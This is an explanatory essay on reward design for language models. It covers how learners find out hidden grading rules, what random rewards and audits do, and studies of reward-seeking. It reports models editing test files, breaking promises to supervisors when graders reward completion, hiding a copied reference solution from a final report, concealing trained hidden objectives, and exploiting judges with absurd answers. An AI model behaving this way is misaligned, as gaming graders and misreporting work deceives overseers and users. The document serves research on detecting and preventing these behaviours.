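Longer training gives the act more chances to appear. The chance that it never appears is about 99% in a run as long as Kimi's, and about 0.5% in 5.3 million episodes, the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. But an agent can do many more tasks after release than in training. If it kept the same habits through 100 million tasks, it would delete backups about 100 times.

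The chance that the agent deletes backups may also change during training. If the grader rewards freeing up disk space, that chance might rise to one in 10,000. The agent would then delete backups about ten times in the next 100,000 episodes, and the penalty would start to have an effect. Penalties for similar acts, such as deleting other files, might also make the agent more careful with backups. The penalty for deleting backups would still be secret in that case, because the agent would be learning from the other penalties.

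The same problem affects rewards for good answers that a model almost never gives. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) study answers of N tokens, with k options per token. An outcome reward is 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise. If the model starts with a probability α of giving the right answer, the number of scored attempts it needs grows roughly as 1/α. For a model that only guesses, α is 1/k^N, or one in 10²⁰ for 20 tokens with ten options each. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method relying on outcome rewards can do much better.

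A process reward, which checks after each token whether the answer is right so far, removes this barrier. The number of checks then grows roughly as N × k, which is 200 in the example. Similarly, a combination lock with 20 ten-digit dials might take up to 10²⁰ tries to open, but 200 are enough if each dial clicks at the right digit. In a small simulation, answers that had almost no chance of being produced at the start stayed that unlikely under outcome rewards but became more likely under process rewards.

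The theory covers simplified models with fixed internal features and a single right answer to each question. A real language model may find a hard answer more easily after practising on related problems. Still, if the model never gives the rewarded answer, an outcome reward is both well hidden and useless, because the model never receives it. Making the reward useful means revealing more of the rule.

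### When the rewards are random

Inferring the reward rule from changes in a model's behaviour can go badly wrong, as experiments with random rewards show. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, using a coin flip to decide whether to reward each answer. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

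The coin flips did affect the weights. When the researchers gave every attempt a reward of zero instead, nothing changed. But the coin flips were unrelated to correctness, so the improvement must have come from somewhere else.

Shao and colleagues trace much of the improvement to the model's existing tendency to write Python code. Before this training, it did so in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. The researchers attribute this to clipping, a feature of the training program that limits how much an update can change the probability of an answer. By their analysis, clipping favours behaviour that is already common, even when the rewards are random. When they turned clipping off, some runs improved and others got worse, apparently by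 chance.

Other researchers explain the gains differently. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had already seen the test problems. On newly made arithmetic problems, the same paper found steady improvement only with correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen et al. (2026) find that clipping makes outputs more predictable but that this isn't enough to improve scores. They propose an explanation that also covers models without contaminated data. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the size of such gains, arguing that several papers, including the one that reported these, understated their models' starting scores. *Checking the Checkers* considers the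 question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

A later experiment shows that the learner makes a large difference. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the open model OLMo-2 on the same stored answers with the same coin-flip rewards. One version came from the end of general pretraining, and the other from slightly later, when it had begun training on more selected data. When both learned from the later version's answers, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7.

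In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. They also prove that the coin flips contain no information about which answers are correct. Replacing the answer key with a completely different one would leave the distribution of possible training runs unchanged. But the gains are erratic. Across twelve versions from the later stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8.

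So an observer who saw Qwen's score rise might well wrongly conclude that the grader rewarded correct answers. A change in behaviour is good evidence about a rule only if other rules would have produced a different change. One way to check is to train a copy of the model on random rewards. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, random rewards reproduced all but 7.7 of the 29.1 points.

The coin flips also show why the number of bits per episode is only an upper limit on what the learner can find out about a rule. A fair coin produces one bit per episode, but none of it is about a rule. This doesn't help a designer who wants to keep a rule secret, because rewards decided by coin flips can't teach the learner any rule.

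### Can noise hide the rule?

A designer might instead keep a real rule and add noise to the training. Prakash and colleagues tried this with differentially private methods and found that they could reconstruct the reward just as well with noise as without it, however much they added.

Differential privacy with a budget of ε guarantees, roughly, that a small change in the private data multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. The experiment's budgets ranged from 0.1, which allows a factor of about 1.1, to 10, which allows about 22,000. A change counted as small if the distance between the two rewards, measured across all the squares of the grid, was at most 1. This doesn't guarantee that large features of the reward, such as where the goal is, stay hidden.

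The amount of noise is another reason to suspect that the attack worked badly everywhere. For the methods based on neural networks, the noise had a standard deviation of 1 at the loosest private setting and 94,229 at the strictest. Noise that large should have left a policy almost nothing to learn from its rewards. If the reconstruction was no worse for those policies than for noise-free ones, it probably recovered little from the noise-free ones either. The published examples are mixed. The attack correctly located an obstacle in one grid but marked a dead end as rewarding in another.

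The two-action model is enough to show that hiding a rule conflicts with teaching it. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the hidden grader rewards A or B. After training, the model takes the rewarded action with probability p, whichever one it is. If the right action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0, the model's average reward is p. An observer who sees the model act once and guesses that the grader rewards that action is also right with probability p.

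The model's success rate therefore equals the observer's. If the observer guesses the rule no better than chance, the model earns an average reward of 0.5, as it did before training. When the model earns 0.95, the observer can identify the rule from a single action 95% of the time.

A privacy guarantee puts a number on this trade-off. If the guarantee covers swapping one rule for the other, the model can be at most e^ε times as likely to take A when the grader rewards A as when it rewards B. So p ≤ e^ε × (1 − p), which gives

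p ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

With a budget of 0.1, the model can take the rewarded action at most 52.5% of the time. The limit rises to 73% with a budget of 1 and to 99.3% with a budget of 5, where the guarantee hides almost nothing.

Noise is more useful when the secret is only a small part of the rule. If 10,000 people rate a model's answers and the reward is their average rating, one person's ratings hardly affect it, so noise could hide that person's opinions and still let the model learn what most people like. But Prakash and colleagues also discuss a recommendation system that trains a separate policy for each user, with that user's ratings as the reward. In that case one person's ratings are the whole rule, so a system that hid them completely could not tailor its recommendations to that person.

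## Does a trained model know what its grader rewards?

The date model may check for leap years out of habit, or it may have formed a representation of a grader that tests leap days and write its functions to satisfy that grader. Training rewards both equally because they produce the same functions. The difference appears only when the model learns something new about the grader, because that information would not change a habit.

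### Habits and beliefs

On the habit account, a reward only strengthens whatever the model was computing when it earned the reward. If the date model scored well because it checked whether the year divides by four, the update makes that check more likely next time. A thought about the grader would also grow stronger, but only if the model had one and it contributed to the answer. Nothing in the update formula makes the learner want the reward.

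Training selects for high reward, but it doesn't necessarily produce models that aim at reward. In the date tasks, anything that selects for high reward selects just as strongly for correct dates. Similarly, evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, but hardly any animals have that as a goal.

On the belief account, a capable model forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. Højmark and colleagues expect training to encourage this, because tracking the grader's preferences earns reward in many environments, whereas a habit of checking leap years helps only in tasks with dates. Language models have also been trained on text about graders and unit tests before their reward training begins, so even the first updates can strengthen existing thoughts about graders. The habit account is therefore more convincing for a simulated robot trained from scratch than for a language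 model.

Suppose the date model came to believe, between two attempts, that its grader had dropped the leap-day test and now rewarded short variable names. If the habit account is right, the next function will handle leap days as before and its variable names will be no shorter. The model's behaviour will change only after new rewards change its weights. If the belief account is right, the names will get shorter on the next attempt, before any update.

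A model could also fall in between, for instance by acting on beliefs about graders in coding tasks and on habits in conversation. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary by setting. Their definition also doesn't specify why a model follows its grader. The model might value approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motivations are at least roughly as plausible as wanting high reward on the current episode.

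A narrower version of the habit account is that ordinary training won't produce a model whose main aim is the reward itself. If such a model could either get the reward or finish the task, but not both, it would reliably choose the reward. The experiments below test whether beliefs about the grader affect what a model does, not whether this narrower claim is true.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

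The obvious experiment is to tell a model in its prompt what the grader rewards and see whether it complies, but capable models may recognise this as a test. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 recognised the test when a grader's preferences conflicted with a user's, and it wrote the code the user's way. A model that sides with users because it expects an evaluator to approve looks just like one that cares about users.

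The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, changed the model's beliefs by training it on synthetic documents instead. They had a language model write about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers, as if some claim were true. One claim was that OpenAI's code grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, more than ordinary loops. They then trained the model under study to predict this text, as in pretraining. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond, so that the model could not imitate the models it read about.

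One such set of documents is not enough, because a model that starts writing comprehensions may be serving the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. In an early experiment, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support EU law and switched to comprehensions.

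So they made the grader disagree with someone. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't) − (share when users prefer them and the grader doesn't)

A model with a fixed habit might write comprehensions 70% of the time in both copies, for a gap of zero. A model that follows the grader might write them 95% of the time in one copy and 10% in the other, for a gap of 85 percentage points. A model that follows users would have a negative gap. Because the gap measures the grader's influence relative to that of users, a model that gave them equal weight would also score zero.

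To compare results across tasks, the researchers use the difference in log-odds, where the odds are the rate divided by one minus the rate. A rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, and so does a rise from 90% to about 93%. The second rise is much smaller in percentage points, mainly because a rate of 90% has less room to increase.

They repeated the procedure with two other stylistic choices: single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. They tested the grader's preference against those of users and OpenAI's leadership, and against a fictional EU law, which served as a control because it should have little influence on a model's coding.

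### The gap over a training run

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run trained only capabilities, with no safety training. They needed 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three stylistic choices, six pairings of authorities and two directions per pairing.

The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whatever the grader was set against. When the documents set users, leadership and EU law against one another, the gaps changed comparatively little or not at all. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on short Python problems and one of the agentic tasks. The evidence was mixed on two other evaluations, and the researchers don't know why.

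The gaps between the other authorities stayed flat, which shows that the late checkpoints had not simply become more obedient to anyone described in a document. The flat gaps are weaker evidence against the possibility that the model slightly favoured the grader from the start and only became better at absorbing documents. In that case, the grader gaps would grow, while the others would stay near zero because there was no preference to amplify. Højmark and colleagues considered this possibility, as well as the longer reasoning of later checkpoints, and judged that neither adequately explains the growth. However, they studied a single training run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short.

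The researchers also made documents about honesty, because quotation marks have no moral importance. In one version, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the roles are reversed. They then gave the model a coding task in which it must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish the job.

The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. Learning that the grader rewards completion rather than honesty therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 at the late checkpoint and about 2 at the early one. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator,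 showed the same pattern.

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore hardly changed its behaviour, while learning that the grader rewards honesty had a large effect. This would make sense if the checkpoint already acted as though its grader rewarded completion, as coding graders usually do. But at the early checkpoint, both versions of the documents pushed the rate well below where it started, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty and promises also made the model more honest overall.

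The 9% result is also uncomfortable because the model's honesty seems to have depended on who was grading it. In that condition the leadership wanted the task done, so the model kept its word even though this went against what it had learned its developers wanted.

Some of the model's written reasoning shows this directly. In a transcript that the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests and would fail an honest answer, so it made the promise and broke it. It also remarked that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass. It might have learned this from its own reward training, but it had just read millions of words about graders, so we can't tell from the transcript where the remark came from.

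*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives an example that needed no documents. When a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, and a stray block of metadata mentioned a grader that rewards even numbers, the model answered 4.

### Does the gap measure what it should?

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please a known authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version favoured the authority it had learned to please. The version trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points. But on the other three evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned that way, and the researchers think their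 training had not fully overcome this.

They also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks with unit tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. The average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheats. The synthetic documents never mentioned editing test files, and a narrow habit of editing them wouldn't explain why this version also changed its Python style to suit the grader.

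For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Kimi had also learned to cheat, but its beliefs about the grader had little effect on its style, roughly as the habit account predicts. Redwood Research had independently formed the impression that Kimi had internalised the training less strongly. But the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have little relevance to a model from another company. A small gap is also hard to interpret because the researchers had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably, and even then models sometimes failed to recall the documents during a task.

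These models all learned the grader's Python preferences from the documents, not from rewards. Reward training seems to have changed how readily o3 and the gpt-oss-120b cheat act on information about their grader.

### Awareness that stays out of the text

A model might have beliefs about its grader without writing them down. On evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model aimed its final action at the grader without mentioning graders.

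Anthropic searched Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity for unstated references to a grader. It sampled tens of thousands of episodes from the model's reinforcement learning and used its tool for translating activity into text at 50 random points in each. Another model then judged whether the translations concerned a grader. In about 5% of episodes they did, even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

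A second check looked for exploitative awareness, meaning signs that the model was adapting its behaviour to game the grader. It found these signs in 0.5% of episodes, a figure that includes episodes whose prompts did mention grading. Anthropic doesn't trust the method to give precise rates. It thinks 5% could be too low because it sampled so few points, and notes that an average over training may not describe the finished model.

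In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic sorted its coding environments by how easily a model could exploit their graders, which in these cases were also models. Awareness of the grader was considerably more common in the easily exploited environments, and almost all exploitative awareness occurred there. Most of the awareness was a passive expectation of a grade.

In one case, a coding agent found the reference solution in a project's history and copied from it. It justified its choice as sensible engineering and did not mention the solution in its final report. A translation of its internal activity into words at that point described reasoning that had to look like good practice rather than like matching the grader. Such translations can be made up, so a single example is weak evidence.

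Better evidence comes from intervening on the model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report, from the same system card, that suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. If the model had not been using the representation, suppressing it should not have had these effects. Anthropic found that the representation mainly affected superficial communication habits, and saw no reason to think it was seriously harming the model's alignment.

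### Biases that no reward taught

Anthropic's models are mostly aware that a grader exists. Knowing what the grader rewards is harder, but an earlier Anthropic experiment produced a model that had this knowledge. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish, and penalising advice to see a doctor.

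The researchers first trained a version of Claude on synthetic documents describing all 52 biases. Many of the documents cited a fictional Oxford study. This training alone hardly changed how often the model exploited the biases. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of them, first with example answers and then with reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that actually had those 47 biases. They kept the other five out of this stage by removing example answers to which any of the five could apply and by giving those biases no weight in the reward.

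The model nevertheless began to exploit the five held-out biases much more often. It also learned new ones at run time. In one test, the researchers showed it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks. They then asked it about a different article, about solar panels, and the model put part of its answer in an unnecessary code block.

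A habit of adding chocolate to recipes can't account for this, because the five biases call for unrelated behaviour that nobody had reinforced. The model must have linked the other 47 by the fact that reward models supposedly rewarded them, and then extended the pattern to these five. The result shows that a model can acquire such a general aim, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary training produces one, because Marks and colleagues designed their training to have this effect.

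The model got its knowledge from documents, as the o3 checkpoints did. The reward would have been the same with or without the five held-out biases, so the updates could not have contained information about them. They only made the model more inclined to use what it had read.

The method of training seems to matter. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. It generalised to the held-out biases when they trained it on pairs of high-reward and low-reward answers, but not when they trained it only to imitate high-reward answers. Perhaps the contrast makes it easier to pick out what high-reward answers share, although the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

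This model could also describe what it was doing. In one conversation it gave a probability both as a percentage and as odds, and ended an answer about photosynthesis by recommending documentaries. When asked why, it attributed both habits to biased reward models. It may have been reciting what it had read rather than reporting what training had done to it, since it cited the Oxford study, which exists only in the synthetic documents, and described the habits as those of AI models in general.

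The experiment by Atkinson and colleagues with invented characters is better evidence that a model can describe itself, because no document listed the preferences that the model came to report. However, the model did not learn those preferences from rewards.

Sheshadri and colleagues then trained their model to conceal its aim. Its confession rate under automated questioning fell to nearly zero, but it kept exploiting the biases as before. So a model's failure to describe its grader is poor evidence that it doesn't represent one.

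The researchers also looked for the aim in the model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates this activity into features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. Among the 20 most active features, they found one that switched on when the model cited a country's population in brackets, added needless decimals, recommended a film or urged people to vote. The same feature responded to the documents describing these biases. Fine-tuning seems to have connected several unrelated behaviours to a common idea and left a trace that an outsider could detect.

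However, the feature never represented a single clear concept, because in the original Llama model it mostly responded to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms. Sheshadri and colleagues also knew which biases to look for, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't. In the original experiment by Marks and colleagues, four teams tried to discover the model's aim without being told it. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded by finding the documents about biases, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

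Training on documents can change a model's behaviour even without later reward training. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on text that discussed reward hacking but contained no examples of it. In their largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on documents in which Claude often hacks its rewards, and fell to 3.5% after training on documents in which it never does. These documents described how AI models behave, so the model may have been imitating the description of itself. More realistic training afterwards removed most of the worst effects, such as overwriting the tests.

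### Which kind of finding out?

The weights of all these models depend on their rewards, and their behaviour fits the rewarded behaviour to some extent. It is harder to tell whether they also represent the grader. The late o3 checkpoint and the gpt-oss-120b model that cheated probably do, at least in coding tasks, since changing what they believed about the grader changed what they did. The model built by Marks and colleagues clearly does, by design. Claude Opus 4.8 and the Fable and Mythos models seem to represent at least the fact that a grader exists, with modest effects on their behaviour. Kimi K2.5 learned to cheat its tests but showed little sign of representing a grader.

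There is less evidence that models represent the rule itself. In these experiments, models that acted on detailed beliefs about their grader's preferences had learned the details from documents or their prompts. To show that rewards alone can teach these details, researchers would have to train a model under an undocumented rule, then check whether it could state the rule or apply it to unfamiliar cases. OpenAI's accidental reward for goblins came close to training under such a rule, but the spread of goblins to other settings could reflect a transferred habit rather than knowledge of the rule.

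However, it is harder to hide the unscored parts of a rule from a model that represents its grader, because the model can read about them or guess them. No update revealed the five held-out biases, but the model exploited them because it had read about them.

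## How should a reward be designed if the learner will find it out?

A learner can only fit a rule that recurs, so a designer may draw the criteria at random in the hope that the learner cannot fit them. For example, instead of running all four tests on the date model's functions, the grader could pick two at random for each group of attempts, so that even the designer would not know in advance which two will count.

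### Random criteria

Suppose the grader uses rule 1 with probability q₁ and rule 2 with probability q₂, and the two rules would give an attempt rewards of r₁ and r₂. Averaging the update formula over the draws gives

average change in weights = α × (q₁r₁ + q₂r₂) × ∇log p(action taken)

The bracketed expression is the attempt's average reward, and adding more rules only adds more terms to it. So on average, the model changes exactly as it would if the grader had always used the average of the rules.

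A date function that fails only the leap-day test scores 0.5 when the grader draws that test, which happens half the time, and 1 otherwise. Its average is 0.75, the same as its score when the grader runs all four tests. If the leap-day test wrongly accepts 29 February 1900, the model will still drift towards the wrong calendar, but with more noise.

This is only approximately true of methods such as GRPO, which divide each group's rewards by their spread. As *GDPO* (2026) points out, scores of 0 and 1 then produce the same update as scores of 0 and 2. Suppose a coin decides between a rule that gives answer A 10 points more than answer B and a rule that gives B 1 point more than A. The average reward favours A by 4.5 points, but if the model has sampled one of each answer, the two rules produce equal and opposite updates after the division, which cancel on average. *A First-Principles Derivation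 of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how, in general, the division gives too much weight to groups with little spread. The learner still fits a fixed blend of the rules, but not their plain average.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical and science questions using rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. The rubrics averaged nearly 30 criteria each. In some runs, the reward left out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, with a new selection at every step. A stronger judge, whose grades never affected the training, also marked the models' answers to separate questions.

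The 8-billion-weight model that saw half of the medical criteria at a time ended up satisfying 97.6% of the full rubric on its training questions, according to the training judge. Without any dropping, the figure was 98.0%. So the model learned the whole rubric from random halves of it, as the averaging argument predicts. (Many criteria say nearly the same thing, which must have made this easier.)

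Dropping criteria reduced reward hacking. On science questions, the stronger judge's score for the ordinary run peaked about a third of the way through and then fell by 21.5 points, while the training judge's score kept rising. The stronger judge's score fell by 18.0 points with 30% of the criteria dropped and by 16.4 points with 50% dropped. Yang and colleagues offer the intuition that random selection adds the most noise to the reward of answers that depend on a single criterion, which would slow the learning of tricks that satisfy only one. They also argue that dropping criteria does more than delay hacking, because the models trained this way mostly wrote better answers at equal levels of undeserved credit. However, nearly every setting had only one training run.

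If their explanation is right, secrecy has nothing to do with it. The noise would be the same if the whole rubric were public.

### Random audits

Suppose a coding agent gains 1 point whenever it skips a required security review. The grader checks for this in one episode out of ten, and deducts P points if it finds that the agent skipped the review. Skipping then earns on average

1 − P/10

so the penalty must exceed 10. With a penalty of 5, skipping still gains half a point on average and the agent learns to do it. With a penalty of 20, it loses a point on average and the agent learns not to.

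The agent shouldn't be able to tell which episodes the grader will check. If something in the prompt revealed this, the agent would learn to do the review only in those episodes, however large the penalty for skipping it.

Hiding the one-in-ten rate achieves nothing. Not knowing the rate won't make the agent more cautious, because the updates depend on the penalties it receives, not on its estimate of the rate. If it skips the review 1,000 times, about 100 of those episodes will bring a penalty, and the combined updates will reflect that.

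The calculation has two limits. One is that the checks have to occur during training. If they are too rare, most runs will never include one, as with the penalty for deleting backups.

The other limit is that the threshold of 10 assumes the training program uses rewards as given, whereas GRPO rescales them within each group of attempts. Suppose four of the eight attempts in a group skip the review. There is a 66% chance that the grader checks none of the four, in which case each gets a multiplier of +1 and each honest attempt gets −1. If the grader catches only one of the four, their multipliers average −0.38 at worst, even with a penalty of a billion points, because a larger penalty also increases the spread that GRPO divides by. Averaged over all possible outcomes, skipping the review gets a multiplier of about +0.5.

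So under GRPO the agent would learn to skip the review no matter how large the penalty was. To prevent this, the grader would have to check about a quarter of the attempts in such a group, and more than half when only one attempt in eight skips the review. A designer who prefers rare checks can use a method that doesn't divide by the spread.

### Rotating the criteria

A designer could also change the criteria on a schedule, hoping the learner will always be fitting an outdated rule. If nothing in the prompt shows which rule applies, this works like choosing the rule at random, only with slower changes. Suppose the grader rewards A in 70% of episodes and B in the other 30%. The learner may follow each change for a while if the periods are long, but the policy with the highest average reward always chooses A, so the rule that rewards B ends up with almost no influence.

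If the prompt shows which rule applies, the learner can learn each rule separately. It might choose A on tasks that mention one client and B on tasks that mention another, and score full marks on both. The clue could be as small as a date or a change in formatting. Yang and colleagues avoided an obvious version of this problem by making the choice of criteria depend on both the question and the training step. If it had depended on the question alone, each question would always have had the same missing criteria, and the model could have learned to ignore them.

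Training cannot yet have revealed a criterion that the grader has never used, because no earlier update can have depended on it. Such a criterion is a fresh test rather than a hidden reward, and it stops being fresh once its scores start to change the weights.

### Why secrecy can work on people

In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study every subject if they didn't know which ones the examiners would choose. Keeping people guessing like this can work because they act on what they expect, before they have had any feedback.

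*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares exams with speed traps. Suppose there are 100 roads and 10 police cars. Speeding on a road is worth 1 to a driver, who knows the size of the fine and the number of police cars but not where they are. The expected fine is therefore a tenth of the actual one. If the fine is 20, the expected fine is 2, so drivers obey the limit on all 100 roads. If the fine is 5, the expected fine is 0.5, so drivers speed everywhere. With the lower fine, the police do better to announce which roads they are on, because drivers will then slow down on those 10.

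An exam can likewise cover only some of the syllabus. Lazear concludes that schools should tell pupils who find learning hard exactly what the test will cover, because they might otherwise study nothing. A vaguer announcement makes pupils who learn easily study more of the subject.

Lazear's drivers make the same calculation as in the audit case, but they make it in advance. They know how often checks happen and what the penalty is, but not where the checks will be.

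In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) study an employer who keeps the pay formula uncertain. Some workers find the first of two tasks easier and others the second, and only the worker knows which. The employer wants effort on both tasks but measures performance imperfectly, and pays a fixed amount plus a rate for each task. If workers know the rates, no menu of such contracts can get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks. A contract that pays enough to attract one kind to their harder task is even more attractive to the other kind, who find that task easy and work only on it.

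The opaque scheme uses a fair coin to decide which task pays more, and the worker chooses how to divide the effort before the flip. The worker knows both possible formulas and the odds. Take the simplest case, in which the coin decides which task pays at all. If the worker does some of both tasks, the difference in effort between them is

effort on easier task − effort on harder task = ln λ / (rβ)

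where λ is how many times more costly the harder task is, r is the worker's aversion to risk and β is the rate of pay. With λ = 1.2 and β = 1, a worker with r = 1 puts about 71% of the effort into the easier task. Doubling r to 2 reduces this to about 61%, because dividing the effort more evenly protects the worker against an unlucky flip. If r is below about 0.4, the worker ignores the harder task completely.

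A risk-averse worker wants higher pay to accept the gamble of an opaque contract. Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent contract is better if the employer knows which task the worker prefers, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough, or if the employer doesn't care enough about balance. The opaque scheme is better than any transparent menu when, for example, workers only slightly prefer one task, or when they are very risk-averse and performance is easy to measure.

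A learner that maximises its average reward is not risk-averse. The coin flip gives the same average reward for either task, so the learner would do only the easier one. A designer could build risk aversion into the training, for example by using the square root of the reward, but then the secret would be unnecessary. Ederer and colleagues point out that for every coin-flip scheme there is a fixed, public pay formula that gives workers the same incentives at a lower cost. They set it aside because it would be complicated and hard for workers to understand. Complexity is hardly a problem when training a program, and a simple formula is often enough. For example, the designer could get balanced effort by rewarding the lower of the two scores.

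Both models describe people who choose before they have learned anything from the scheme. If an employer kept using one secret formula, its workers would soon figure it out. A formula with a fixed amount and two rates has three unknowns, so a worker who knows the measured performance on each task can usually solve for them from three payslips. If the employer flipped a coin every month to choose between two formulas, workers still couldn't predict the next flip, but they would learn both formulas and the odds from their payslips, and the model assumes they already know these. Similarly, drivers who are fined often enough will learn where the police park if the spot never changes, but they can't learn the next spot if the police choose it at random.

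A language model that acts on beliefs about its grader could respond to uncertainty as these people do, at least at first. It might do every security review because it believes it might be checked. But if checks are too rare or penalties too small, attempts that skip the review will earn more reward on average, and the updates will favour skipping, whatever the model believed at the start.

### Assume that the learner knows

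Before training, a designer should therefore ask how someone who knew the whole reward rule would act to get the highest possible score. If that behavior is unwanted, the designer should fix the rule rather than try to hide it. Knowing the whole rule includes knowing the grader's code, its mistakes and how often it checks, but not the outcomes of random draws it hasn't made yet.

In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) uses the term "invariance" for a similar requirement. A designed reward is invariant if the policies that are best under it are also best at the real task.

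In the security review case, someone who knew that the penalty was 5 and the audit rate one in ten would skip every review, so the designer has to raise the penalty or the rate. In the Kimi run, a reward that only counted new features would have given the model an incentive to break an old one whenever that helped it pass more of the new checks. Mehta and colleagues gave zero to any attempt that broke something, partly to remove that incentive.

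Rubrics are harder to repair because judges make mistakes too. Someone who knew that a judge rewards "well-organized" answers might start every answer with a neat bulleted summary, whatever it contained. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair flaws in rubrics before training. More capable learners are unlikely to solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared models of three sizes, from 7 to 32 billion weights, all trained with the same judge. For each model, a panel of stronger judges initially rejected about 39% of newly credited criteria, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points during training.

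Asking the full-knowledge question can reveal more flaws than a designer has time to fix, including some that the learner would never reach. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) offers a way to decide which are urgent. Lyu, Zhao and Qin trained a small model on mathematics problems with language models as judges. Some of these judges accept absurd answers. One marked a lone opening brace correct on 63% of problems, and the words "Thought process:" correct on 61%.

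For each absurd answer, the researchers multiplied how often the model produced it before training by how often the judge accepted it, which gives the rate at which the answer will earn rewards at first. In all 12 of the main runs in which the model exploited its judge, it first exploited the answer with the highest product. The answer with the highest acceptance rate was exploited first in only 6 of the 12. A flaw is therefore most urgent to fix if the model already triggers it fairly often and the grader usually rewards the answer.

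Fixing only the grader's most urgent flaw doesn't delay exploitation much. Lyu and colleagues repeated the training in two runs, with the grader now rejecting the answer that the model had exploited first. The model exploited a different answer instead, starting only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. Answers that the grader accepts more often can also take over later in training.

These results come from one small model and 14 known kinds of absurd answer. The model rarely produced them on its own, so the researchers first fine-tuned it to produce them sometimes.

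### Hidden tests as a reward

If the reward is for passing unit tests, someone who knew every hidden test could write a function that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. This is called special-casing, and it earns full marks without solving the problem. So a fixed file of tests fails the full-knowledge check even if nobody leaks it.

The date model could learn to hard-code a test's answer without seeing the file. Suppose one of its tests uses 29 February 2024, which was a Thursday, and the model has trouble with leap years. Among thousands of attempts, a few functions may contain a line that returns "Thursday" for that date, since it is an obvious one to test. Those functions score higher, so the line becomes more common. This would be unlikely in a run like Kimi's, which visited each task about once, but much more likely in a run that kept returning to the same tasks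 and tests.

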